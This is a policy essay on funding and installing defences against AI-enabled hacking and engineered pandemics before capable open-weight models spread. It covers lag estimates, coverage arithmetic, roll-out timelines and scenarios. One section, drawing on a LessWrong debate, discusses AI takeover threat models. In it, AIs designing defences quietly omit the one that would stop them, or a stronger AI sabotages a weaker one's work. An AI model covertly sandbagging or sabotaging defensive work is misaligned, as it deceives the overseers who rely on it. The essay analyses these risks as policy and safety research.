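| Far-UVC lamps and filters | Guaranteed sales for proven equipment, then grants and a building rule | Electricity and replacement parts in older buildings |
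| Open-source repairs | Retroactive or quadratic funding, and duties on companies that sell the software | Installing the patches, and systems too old to receive them |
| Water companies and hospitals | Mandates for cheap measures, a levy for shared security teams, and insurance for recovery | New control equipment and enough staff to run a plant by hand |

Many of these arrangements don't pay for upkeep because they reward a single event, such as a sale, an invention or a repair. A funder can avoid this by paying for results over time. For example, it could pay a school $60 a year for five years, as long as a sensor showed that the school's air filter was working, instead of giving $300 towards the purchase. The school would then have a reason to replace the filter, but it would need a loan to buy the unit.

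Upkeep could cost American water and wastewater systems about $1 billion a year. If all of the roughly 170,000 systems shared security teams in groups of twenty, as in the earlier example, they would need 8,500 teams at $120,000 a year each. The 1% levy on investment would have covered a third of the total.

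## Whether defences can be installed before the capability spreads

Even if a government passed the levy tomorrow and the shared security teams had their billion dollars a year, they would still have to hire people, visit thousands of plants and order equipment that may take months to arrive. Anyone might soon be able to download a model that helps people attack those plants, so the defences have to be paid for early enough to be working by then.

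### How much time defenders have

Developers run closed models on their own servers, and open-weight models usually catch up some months later. Researchers measure the delay by finding when a closed model first scored as well on tests as a given open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January.

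In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no defenders, so real ones would be harder to attack.

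There are two newer estimates. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures general ability and shows that the lag is shortest when a new open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
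| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That judgement is compatible with a lag of a few months, because closed models improved a great deal in that time.

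These figures describe the past, and AISI warns that its own result can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the leap that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. That summer, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. By October, that reassurance no longer held. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers had used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though they started from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

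### Why the lag is only part of the time

Defenders may have longer than the lag suggests, because they can start before the closed model exists and attackers may need time to learn to use the open one:

time to prepare = warning before the closed model + open-weight lag + time attackers need to learn

Toner counts the warning as part of her adaptation buffer. Companies already test how much their models help novices with biological weapons, and a rising score can show what the next model will be able to do.

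The attackers' learning time is harder to estimate. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that someone with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website. A few weeks earlier he had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little seemed to have changed. A rush of serious flaws followed, including the one in PHP, and people called it "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. Somebody who wants to make a biological virus has more to learn, since a model can explain laboratory work but cannot do it for them.

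Computing costs won't delay attackers for long. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models it also tested. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier models within a year.

The time to install defences can also disappear. Toner worries that somebody will find a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. In Semgrep's tests, the software around a model made more difference than the choice of model. If somebody publishes much better software of this kind, every existing copy of an open-weight model becomes more dangerous that day.

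On optimistic assumptions, defenders have sixteen months: six months' warning, a four-month lag and another six months while attackers learn. American agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead, so a warning in June 2026 would normally lead to new money in October 2027 at the earliest. All sixteen months would pass before anyone bought a filter. Congress can move much faster, as it did after the anthrax letters, but in that case it acted after the attack.

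### How much has to be installed

Defenders don't need to protect everybody, but they may need to protect more people than the hopeful estimates suggest. Buterin estimates that better air would cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system would cut it 1.5-fold. These multiply to an 18-fold cut, which he thinks would stop even measles.

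This is the result with complete coverage. A fourfold cut prevents 75% of infections where the measure applies, a threefold cut prevents about 67%, and a 1.5-fold cut about 33%. If each measure covers a share c of transmission, evenly and independently of the others, the share of transmission left is

(1 − 0.75c) × (1 − 0.667c) × (1 − 0.333c)

With 30% coverage, this is 0.775 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.56, so transmission falls only 1.8-fold. Whether that is enough depends on the disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the number falls below 1. The table starts from a disease with a reproduction number of 6:

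| Coverage of each measure | Cut in transmission | New reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8-fold | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 75% | 6.1-fold | 0.98 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.5 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.3 |

Stopping this disease would require about 75% coverage for each measure. Stopping a virus with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the original Covid-19 virus, would require about 52%, and stopping measles, at 15, about 97%. Installing the first half of the equipment would therefore achieve much less than half of Buterin's 18-fold cut, but it would still slow the outbreak and give people more time to make a vaccine.

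These figures also rely on Buterin's factors being correct. In the example classroom, nine air changes an hour would achieve roughly the fourfold cut assumed for cleaner air, but only if nobody caught the disease at close range.

### What clustering changes

In practice, coverage would be uneven, and a government could benefit from this by starting with the places where people infect each other most. If filters in the busiest 30% of rooms covered 60% of transmission, and the other two measures also reached 60%, the cut would be 3.8-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

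Without such a plan, the same people would probably get all three measures. A rich district might have filtered offices, instant tests and the latest immune treatments, while a poor one had none. If 30% of transmission falls 18-fold and the other 70% does not change, total transmission falls only 1.4-fold. Even at 75% coverage, the reproduction number would be about 1.75 instead of 0.98, and stopping the outbreak would take about 88% coverage.

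These averages also assume that people from the two districts mix freely. If they mostly meet their own neighbours, the disease can keep spreading in the unprotected district whatever the national average. With a reproduction number of 6, it can do so if more than a sixth of the people whom residents infect live in that district too.

A visitor who brings the virus into the protected district would start a chain of only about 1.5 infections on average, including the visitor's own. The district therefore gets much of the benefit of its own spending, which makes its protection more like a club good and gives residents a reason to pay for it. Clustering could get the first equipment installed sooner but make it harder to install the rest.

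### How long similar roll-outs have taken

Nobody has yet installed clean air or virus sensors across a whole country, but other large programmes give some idea of how fast it could be done. The last column shows how long each would take to go from zero to 75% coverage at its average pace. These estimates are rough because most programmes start slowly and then speed up.

| Programme | What happened | Time to reach 75% |
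|---|---|---|
| Lead pipes in Newark, New Jersey | About 23,000 replaced in just under three years | About 2 years |
| American weather radars | About 160 installed between 1992 and 1997 | About 4 years |
| CDC sewage monitoring | About 16% of the population covered in its first 17 months | 6 to 7 years |
| LED bulbs in American homes | Main lighting in 4% of homes in 2015 and 47% in 2020 | About 9 years |
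| British smart meters | About two-thirds of meters between 2011 and 2024 | About 15 years |
| Energy renovations in the EU | About 1% of buildings a year | 75 years |

Even at Newark's pace, crews would cover less than half of a city if the lag were sixteen months, the optimistic case. A four-month lag would leave time for little more than ordering the parts.

Newark first expected to take up to ten years to replace its lead pipes. The work went faster because the county borrowed $120 million, homeowners paid nothing, and the city passed a rule that let crews replace a pipe without the owner's permission. Flint, Michigan, also had outside money, but replacing about 11,000 pipes there took from 2016 to 2025, partly because the city's records didn't show which homes had lead ones.

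Paying for a defence evidently doesn't ensure that it gets installed. Britain's smart meters also had a secure source of money, since energy companies recovered the cost through customers' bills. The government had planned to finish installing them by 2020, but installers needed an appointment at every home, households could refuse, and many early meters stopped working properly when customers changed supplier.

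The EU's figure of 1% a year is too low for portable filters, which only need to be plugged in. It is a better guide to new ventilation ducts, which builders usually install during renovations. Similarly, a water company can change a password in an afternoon but may wait years to replace its controllers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

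This comparison is a strong reason not to wait for a warning before buying equipment that takes a long time to put in place. Fortunately, some of the slowest defences depend least on a warning. A school can install filters years before anybody knows which virus to expect. Nobody can repair a flaw in a program until somebody finds it, but the repair takes much less time.

### Could AI do the installing?

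Buterin's best answer to all this is that the past may be a poor guide. He agrees that people are slow and that much of government still runs on paper. But if the strongest AI in *AI 2027* can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters. His argument needs five premises:

1. AI can direct construction on an enormous scale.
2. A slightly weaker AI can do the same on a smaller scale.
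3. Fitting filters and sensors is much easier than covering a continent with factories.
4. The weaker AI is under the control of people who want the defences, or wants them itself.
5. Somebody provides the money and materials, and owners let the installers in.

The third premise seems clearly right, and the second follows fairly naturally from the first. Anyone who believes AI could industrialise the prairies in a few years can't also believe that fitting meters in British homes would take fifteen.

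The first premise is reasonable in a reply to *AI 2027*, which assumes it. It is much weaker in a scenario about misuse, because the danger could come years before the robots. A model that only produces text can help someone attack a hospital's computers or make a virus, but it can't install a lamp. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun in 2025, when no AI could have installed defences in a school.

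An AI that wants to take over the world would also need time for physical work. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion (Kokotajlo, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that building on such a scale would take several years, so a defender six months behind could still keep up. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks six months is probably too long, because the stronger AI could invent an attack the weaker one had not thought of, or sabotage its work. Neither offers measurements. Davidson's argument applies to an AI that needs its own factories, but not to a terrorist group that needs only one laboratory.

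The fourth premise caused the most disagreement. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI and its company could deploy countermeasures against any particular attack quickly enough. But he expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, leaving no friendly AI of similar strength. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. Even then, he thinks making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months.

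Abram Demski adds that if all the best AIs were on the same side, they would also be designing the defences and could quietly fail to produce whichever one mattered. Davidson replies that human experts could list promising defences themselves and grow suspicious if the AI left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. An AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it, just as a company can neglect a sensible reform without anyone concluding that it is evil.

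Buterin anticipates part of this. He says collective defences would work only if the hostile AI did not control every local security force, could not hack everyone's defences at once, and had not persuaded people that defence was pointless. Kokotajlo thinks these conditions might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but not a loss in the longer war that followed. This dispute matters less for misuse, where a trustworthy AI may well be available and the difficulty is getting anyone to use it.

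The remaining obstacles are money and permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says in the same discussion that Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. The anthrax letters are a partial counterexample, but he is right that having the technology doesn't mean people will pay for it. Another commenter, Viliam, guesses that fewer than 1% of people would prepare even if preparing became cheaper. This is probably too pessimistic for defences that a school or transport company could install for everyone, but defences that households must buy for themselves probably won't be widely adopted.

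Needing permission may be the defender's biggest disadvantage. The AI in the story builds on the prairies without asking anybody. A law-abiding rival would have to ask every landlord, follow electrical codes and prove its lamps were safe for eyes. A government could remove some of these delays by approving standard designs in advance, and could give installers the kind of access Newark gave its plumbers. It should be more careful about giving an AI access to every building and water plant, because an untrustworthy one could use that access to do harm.

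### What cheaper defences do to free-riding

AI may make defences cheaper to design and manufacture long before it can install them, but someone still has to pay. In the example of the ten cities, the first sewage laboratory costs 100 and is worth 30 to each city. If AI cuts the cost to 40, still no city would build it alone, even though it would be worth 300 to the ten cities together.

Things change once the cost falls below what one city gains. At 25, any of the ten would pay for the first laboratory by itself if it expected nobody else to. The other laboratories are worth less to each city, so they need a larger fall:

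| Cost of each laboratory | How many one city would build alone | How many of the four are worth building for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

As laboratories get cheaper, the shortfall at first grows from three to four, because more of them are worth building. It disappears only when they are very cheap, and even then each city may wait for another to pay.

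LED bulbs show how well private purchases can provide a public good. As prices fell, families bought them to save on electricity, and everyone else got less pollution without anyone having to work out how to charge them for it. But a family can see the saving on its bill, while an office that installs air filters can't see which colds they prevented.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example of two firms, a fall in the cost of protection from 250 to 150 would also solve the problem without a subsidy.

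How far costs fall depends on which costs AI reduces. If AI halved the £240 price of a care home's filter unit but left the cost of electricity and replacement filters unchanged, the five-year cost would fall from £685 to £565, or about 18%. A robot that changed the filters might help more than an AI that designed a better filter. Similarly, cheaper patches save little for a hospital whose main expense is testing and installing them.

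AI can also increase a defence's value to its buyer by making attacks more likely. For the small water utility considered earlier, protection worth $10,000 a year did not justify paying $24,000 for a fifth of a security team. If AI tripled the chance of a serious attack, both with the team and without it, the same protection would be worth $30,000, and the utility would have its own reason to pay. But its managers would have to recognise the higher risk before an attack made it obvious, and then wait for the team to hire someone.

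## What the scenario becomes if the defences are late

A water company that hires its security team a year late may come to no harm if nobody attacks it during that year. A country with late defences could be equally lucky. It could also suffer a catastrophe, restrict AI in a hurry, protect only its richer places, or go through years of damage before it catches up. Several of these could happen in turn.

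### One attack succeeds

Toner opposes strict long-term controls on AI but accepts most of the reasoning behind them. She agrees that better AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt one, that society can't reliably stop such attacks today, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. If the defences never arrive, these premises lead to Bostrom's vulnerable world.

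Good but incomplete defences may only postpone a successful attack. If they stop 95% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they stop 99%, the chance is 18%.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each, describes a near miss of this kind. In the "Take-off" scenario, a terrorist group uses a free model without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus. The group finds a laboratory that makes DNA without screening orders, and releases the virus at an international airport. Intelligence agencies have already noticed suspicious signals, so the authorities cancel flights just in time, and a strict lockdown stops the outbreak after a few deaths.

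Governments only then require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings and "resume" large-scale wastewater monitoring, which implies they had let it lapse. The country in this story survives mainly because its intelligence agencies were quick. If they had been slower, it would have faced the same virus with few of the defences on Buterin's list.

### Governments restrict AI in a hurry

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". They call an action more extraordinary if it responds to harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. To keep dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and limit access even to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan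 expect these measures to be more burdensome and less effective than resilience.

Their historical examples suggest that such restrictions sometimes shrink later. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software until court rulings and executive decisions reversed the policy. But the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite kept growing.

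Relying on restrictions can also leave a country worse prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the controls, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had built up defences in the meantime. In "Decentralised mayhem", another of the Centre's stories, the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large open-weight models in 2028, when versions without safeguards have already been circulating for months.

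A slowdown could still help if people used the time, though extra years would achieve little for a school that had no money for filters. Buterin favours a slowdown, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware, because it would give society longer to prepare. He worries that groups close to the military would demand an exemption. He also opposes relying on one dominant power to watch everyone, since a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

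### Some places are safe and others learn from damage

A contributor to *The dual use gap*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking who receives defensive AI instead of whether AI favours attack or defence. Even if defensive tools improve faster than offensive ones, local governments, small organisations and open-source maintainers may lack the tools or the staff to use them. This happens in "Take-off", where AI-powered cyberdefence is too expensive for many regions and poorly equipped sectors suffer frequent outages.

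This unequal protection could last a long time, because well-protected companies would have little reason to pay for everyone else and official figures might look reassuring. For example, the American government could truthfully report that 92% of people had secure water even if the small systems, which make up about four in five water systems, had no protection. Unequal protection against disease is less stable, because infections spread between districts.

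The damage may also persuade people to catch up on defences, a pattern Kapoor and Narayanan find in the history of the internet. Similarly, Schneier writes in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI gives average criminals a large advantage by making rare skills easy to obtain, but that defenders may then adopt the same tools in overlapping phases, beginning with the researchers who look for flaws.

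In "Decentralised mayhem", defences take about half a year to catch up. By December 2027, a research group has broken a model's safeguards, and versions without them soon spread online. The model's developer urges everyone to improve their security, but few do. Hackers then use these versions, and ransomware hits shops, delivery networks and town governments. By the middle of 2028, small companies are buying protection from AI developers and resent having to pay for it, because the industry's own open models created the danger.

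Building defences late works only if people survive the early attacks and learn something useful about the next ones. Ransomware usually meets both conditions. An engineered virus might meet neither, because the first could kill millions and the next attacker could choose a very different one. Even for the early internet, Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government help with security would have reduced the harm.

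### Nothing terrible happens

Capable attackers may stay rare. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack must still obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. In the Centre's most cheerful ending, "A bright winter", nobody ever uses AI to make a new bioweapon, partly because biological models can't accurately simulate specific viral mutations. This is partly good luck, but international rules have also made biological supplies harder to misuse, and essential services have strong cyberdefences.

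Years without a successful attack could mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Records of failed and abandoned attempts would help to distinguish the two.

### Would partial defences deter anyone?

Buterin's claim that even partial defences would deter a powerful AI gives another reason why an attack might never come. A simple model shows how much this depends on the attacker. Suppose success would bring a gain G, failure would cost L, and the chance of success is p. Attacking is worthwhile if

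p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

With invented values, three attackers would decide as follows:

| Attacker | Cost of failure compared with gain from success | Attacks if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI that already has great power | 9 times as large | 90% |
| Criminal gang | One quarter as large | 20% |
| Group that doesn't fear failure | Nothing | 0% |

If partial defences cut the chance of success from 95% to 50%, the AI stops and the other two go ahead. Buterin's claim therefore holds for the AI, but not for a group that doesn't fear failure.

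Such a group may even be satisfied with partial failure. The anthrax letters frightened a whole country, although they killed far fewer people than a successful large release would have.

Defences can also divert these attackers to other kinds of attack, because even fanatics have limited time and materials. Suppose a group is certain to succeed at a bombing, and values it at a tenth of a successful virus release. It would choose the bombing once the virus had less than a 10% chance of success. People would still die, but probably far fewer. Diverting attackers in this way takes much stronger defences than deterring the AI does.

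### Is provision really the weak point?

The scenario may fail because people don't pay for the defences, install them in time or maintain them. But it could also fail because the defences are too weak, or because attack is inherently cheaper in some fields. If the threat was overstated, the lack of defences may hardly matter. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see |
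|---|---|
| Too little provision | Protected places suffer much less than similar unprotected ones |
| Defences too weak | Protected places do about as badly, even with equipment of the right size switched on |
| Attack inherently cheaper | Each defence works for a while, then attackers get round it for less than it cost |
| Threat overstated | Few serious attempts on anyone, long after capable models became free |

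Comparing towns that buy protection with towns that don't could mislead, because those that buy it are often richer and have newer equipment. If a government can't protect every utility in the first year, it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare them with those still waiting.

So far, the evidence for underprovision is strongest for software. Mozilla's paid engineers fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, while open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Sewage sequencing fits the pattern too, since more money buys earlier detection. But Equifax and UnitedHealth could easily afford the precautions they failed to take, so bigger budgets would not prevent every failure.

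There is still a serious possibility that clean-air equipment is a weak defence. The care-home trials found no clear benefit, though the filters may have been too small. Larger trials would help to settle this, but they are also a public good, so underfunding may be part of the reason we don't know whether the equipment works.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that attackers have a built-in advantage, because defensive AI has to obey the law and a hostile AI that wins in one important field might break the defences in all the others. The post recommends several imperfect layers of protection but concludes that the balance is uncertain. If this is right, a government could still lose even if it funded every defence it knew about.

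Buterin disagrees about software, where he expects defenders to win in the end. Part of his evidence, a fall in bug rates, is fairly weak because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. He also says that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. He thinks we can see more clearly how to defend against these, but paying for all the filters and sensors on his list would not protect us from them.

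The hardest question to settle is whether the threat was overstated. October's rush of serious software flaws makes that less likely for hacking. For engineered pandemics, a quiet decade would be weak evidence that it was, since even at a 2% yearly risk most decades would pass without one.

Underprovision therefore seems the most likely weak point for software repair, small utilities and virus detection. Better trials are needed to tell whether this is also true of clean air.

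### Multiplying the chances

One way to organise these doubts is to give each step a probability. Suppose a defence has a 0.8 chance of working. If it works, it has a 0.5 chance of being funded. If it is funded, the chance of timely installation is 0.4, and if that happens, the chance of proper upkeep is 0.8. The chance that all four go well is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, or about 13%

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
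|---|---|---|
| It doesn't work | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| It works, but nobody funds it | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| It has funding, but arrives too late | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 24% |
| It arrives in time, but upkeep fails | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 3% |
| It is working when needed | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 13% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.4 is the probability that a funded defence is installed on time. Lowering it because the funding might never come would count that risk twice.

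With these numbers, guaranteed funding would double the result to 26%, while proof that the defence works would raise it only to 16%. Even with guaranteed funding, the defence would arrive too late 48% of the time.

The result is lower if the money depends on a disaster. Suppose the 0.5 chance of funding consists of a 0.1 chance that the money comes in advance and a 0.4 chance that it comes only after a disaster. Money that arrives afterwards can't protect anyone from the disaster that prompted it. For the first disaster, 0.1 therefore replaces 0.5, and the product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or less than 3%.

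The chance might be much better for a second disaster. If the first disaster raised the chance of funding to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the product would be 23%, though the response to COVID-19 suggests that 0.9 could be too high. Either way, the single figure of 13% doesn't show that the country is almost unprotected in the first disaster.

These numbers are guesses, because nobody has counted how often societies succeed in funding their defences. If each of the four chances were 0.1 lower, the product would be 6%, and if each were 0.1 higher, it would be 24%. The choice of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding a fifth, such as a 0.8 chance that officials respond properly to a warning, would lower the product from 13% to 10%.

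The exercise still helps to show where people disagree, even when their estimates match. Two advisers may both say 13%, but if one of them doubts that the filters will work, she should ask for a trial. The other may expect the filters to work but doubt that the finance ministry will fund them, in which case he should ask for a budget.

### What published scenarios vary

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five futures from six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Investment in defences is not one of them. The security scale, from 1 to 5, covers how well people can control AI systems and how much harm malicious users do.

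Two of its futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", each have a capability score of 1. Defence generally keeps pace with attack in "Slow Burn", which scores 4 for security, while attackers generally stay ahead in "Open Frontier", which scores 2. Part of the difference is that open-weight models are much closer to the frontier in "Open Frontier". But safety research suffers from investment cutbacks in both, and neither gives a budget for defending hospitals or utilities, so readers can't tell whether enough spending would have made "Open Frontier" safer.

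The Government Office for Science has a good reason for leaving new British policy out of its scenarios. Departments can then test their own plans against each one. A health department could use "Open Frontier" to ask what would happen if it bought filters in 2027. But companies and foreign governments also pay for defences, and the scenarios could have included their spending as one of the uncertainties.

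The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 possible factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, call the method morphological analysis. Researchers list the combinations, discard those that seem inconsistent or unhelpful, and group the rest into stories.

The Centre for Future Generations does not include public spending on defences among the factors listed in its account of the method. The closest factor is "guardrails against misuse", meaning safeguards inside closed AI models and biological design tools. The Centre also left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because stories about misuse seemed more useful to policymakers and "not because it is unlikely". This omission excludes the defensive-diffusion scenario almost by definition.

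The Centre's stories do mention defences. In "Take-off", the American government agrees to speed up the adoption of defensive tools before a company releases a powerful open-weight model. This is the right order, but the story doesn't say who pays or how many hospitals have the tools on release day.

A scenario writer could add those details in a few sentences. Instead of "by 2029, clean air protects the nation's schools", she could write that Parliament votes £137 million in 2027 to put two filter units in each of 100,000 classrooms and run them for five years. (This uses the care-home trial's estimate of £685 per unit.) By the end of 2028, installers have reached 45,000 classrooms, and nobody has yet agreed to pay for replacement filters after 2032. She could also write a version with the same AI models in which Parliament votes against the funding. If the ending stays the same, the outcome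 of her scenario did not depend on whether the filters were provided.

### Signs to watch

The Government Office for Science suggests that policymakers ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards, but it sets no thresholds. The ones below are proposals for the United States at the end of 2028:

| Indicator | Recent figure | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
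| Federal money for metagenomic surveillance | Approved by a House committee, not yet law | $100 million a year in law | No dedicated money |
| Time to fix half of the flaws that attackers already use | About 55 days | 5 days or less | More than 30 days |
| Open-source flaws patched for each new one reported | About 0.15 | More than 1 | Less than 0.5 |
| Classrooms that can reach nine air changes an hour | Unknown, probably few | Half | Less than a tenth |
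| Small rural water systems in contact with the free monitoring scheme | About 1 in 250 | Half | Less than a tenth |
| Equipment still working two years after a grant ends | Unknown | 90% | Less than 70% |

Some of these thresholds have a definite basis. The Institute for Progress proposed the $100 million, and mass attacks on newly listed flaws typically begin within five days. The backlog starts to shrink once maintainers patch more than one flaw for each new report. Covering roughly half of classrooms could stop a virus like the original Covid-19 one, if other buildings and the other two measures on Buterin's list reached the same level. The rest are rough judgements, and all the dates should be earlier if open-weight models catch up faster than expected.

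Spending is the easiest of these to track but also to misread, since a government can fund filters that stay in a warehouse. Inspectors should visit a random sample of schools and utilities to check what equipment is running. They could also report the results for poor districts separately, because a good national average can hide places with no protection.

The indicators will be more useful if governments decide beforehand what to do about a bad result. For example, if most hospitals still took more than 30 days to fix urgent flaws, officials could ask developers to hold back a new open-weight model for a few months, and could send repair teams in the meantime. Toner supports short delays of this kind, which would be much easier to reverse than a ban passed after an attack.
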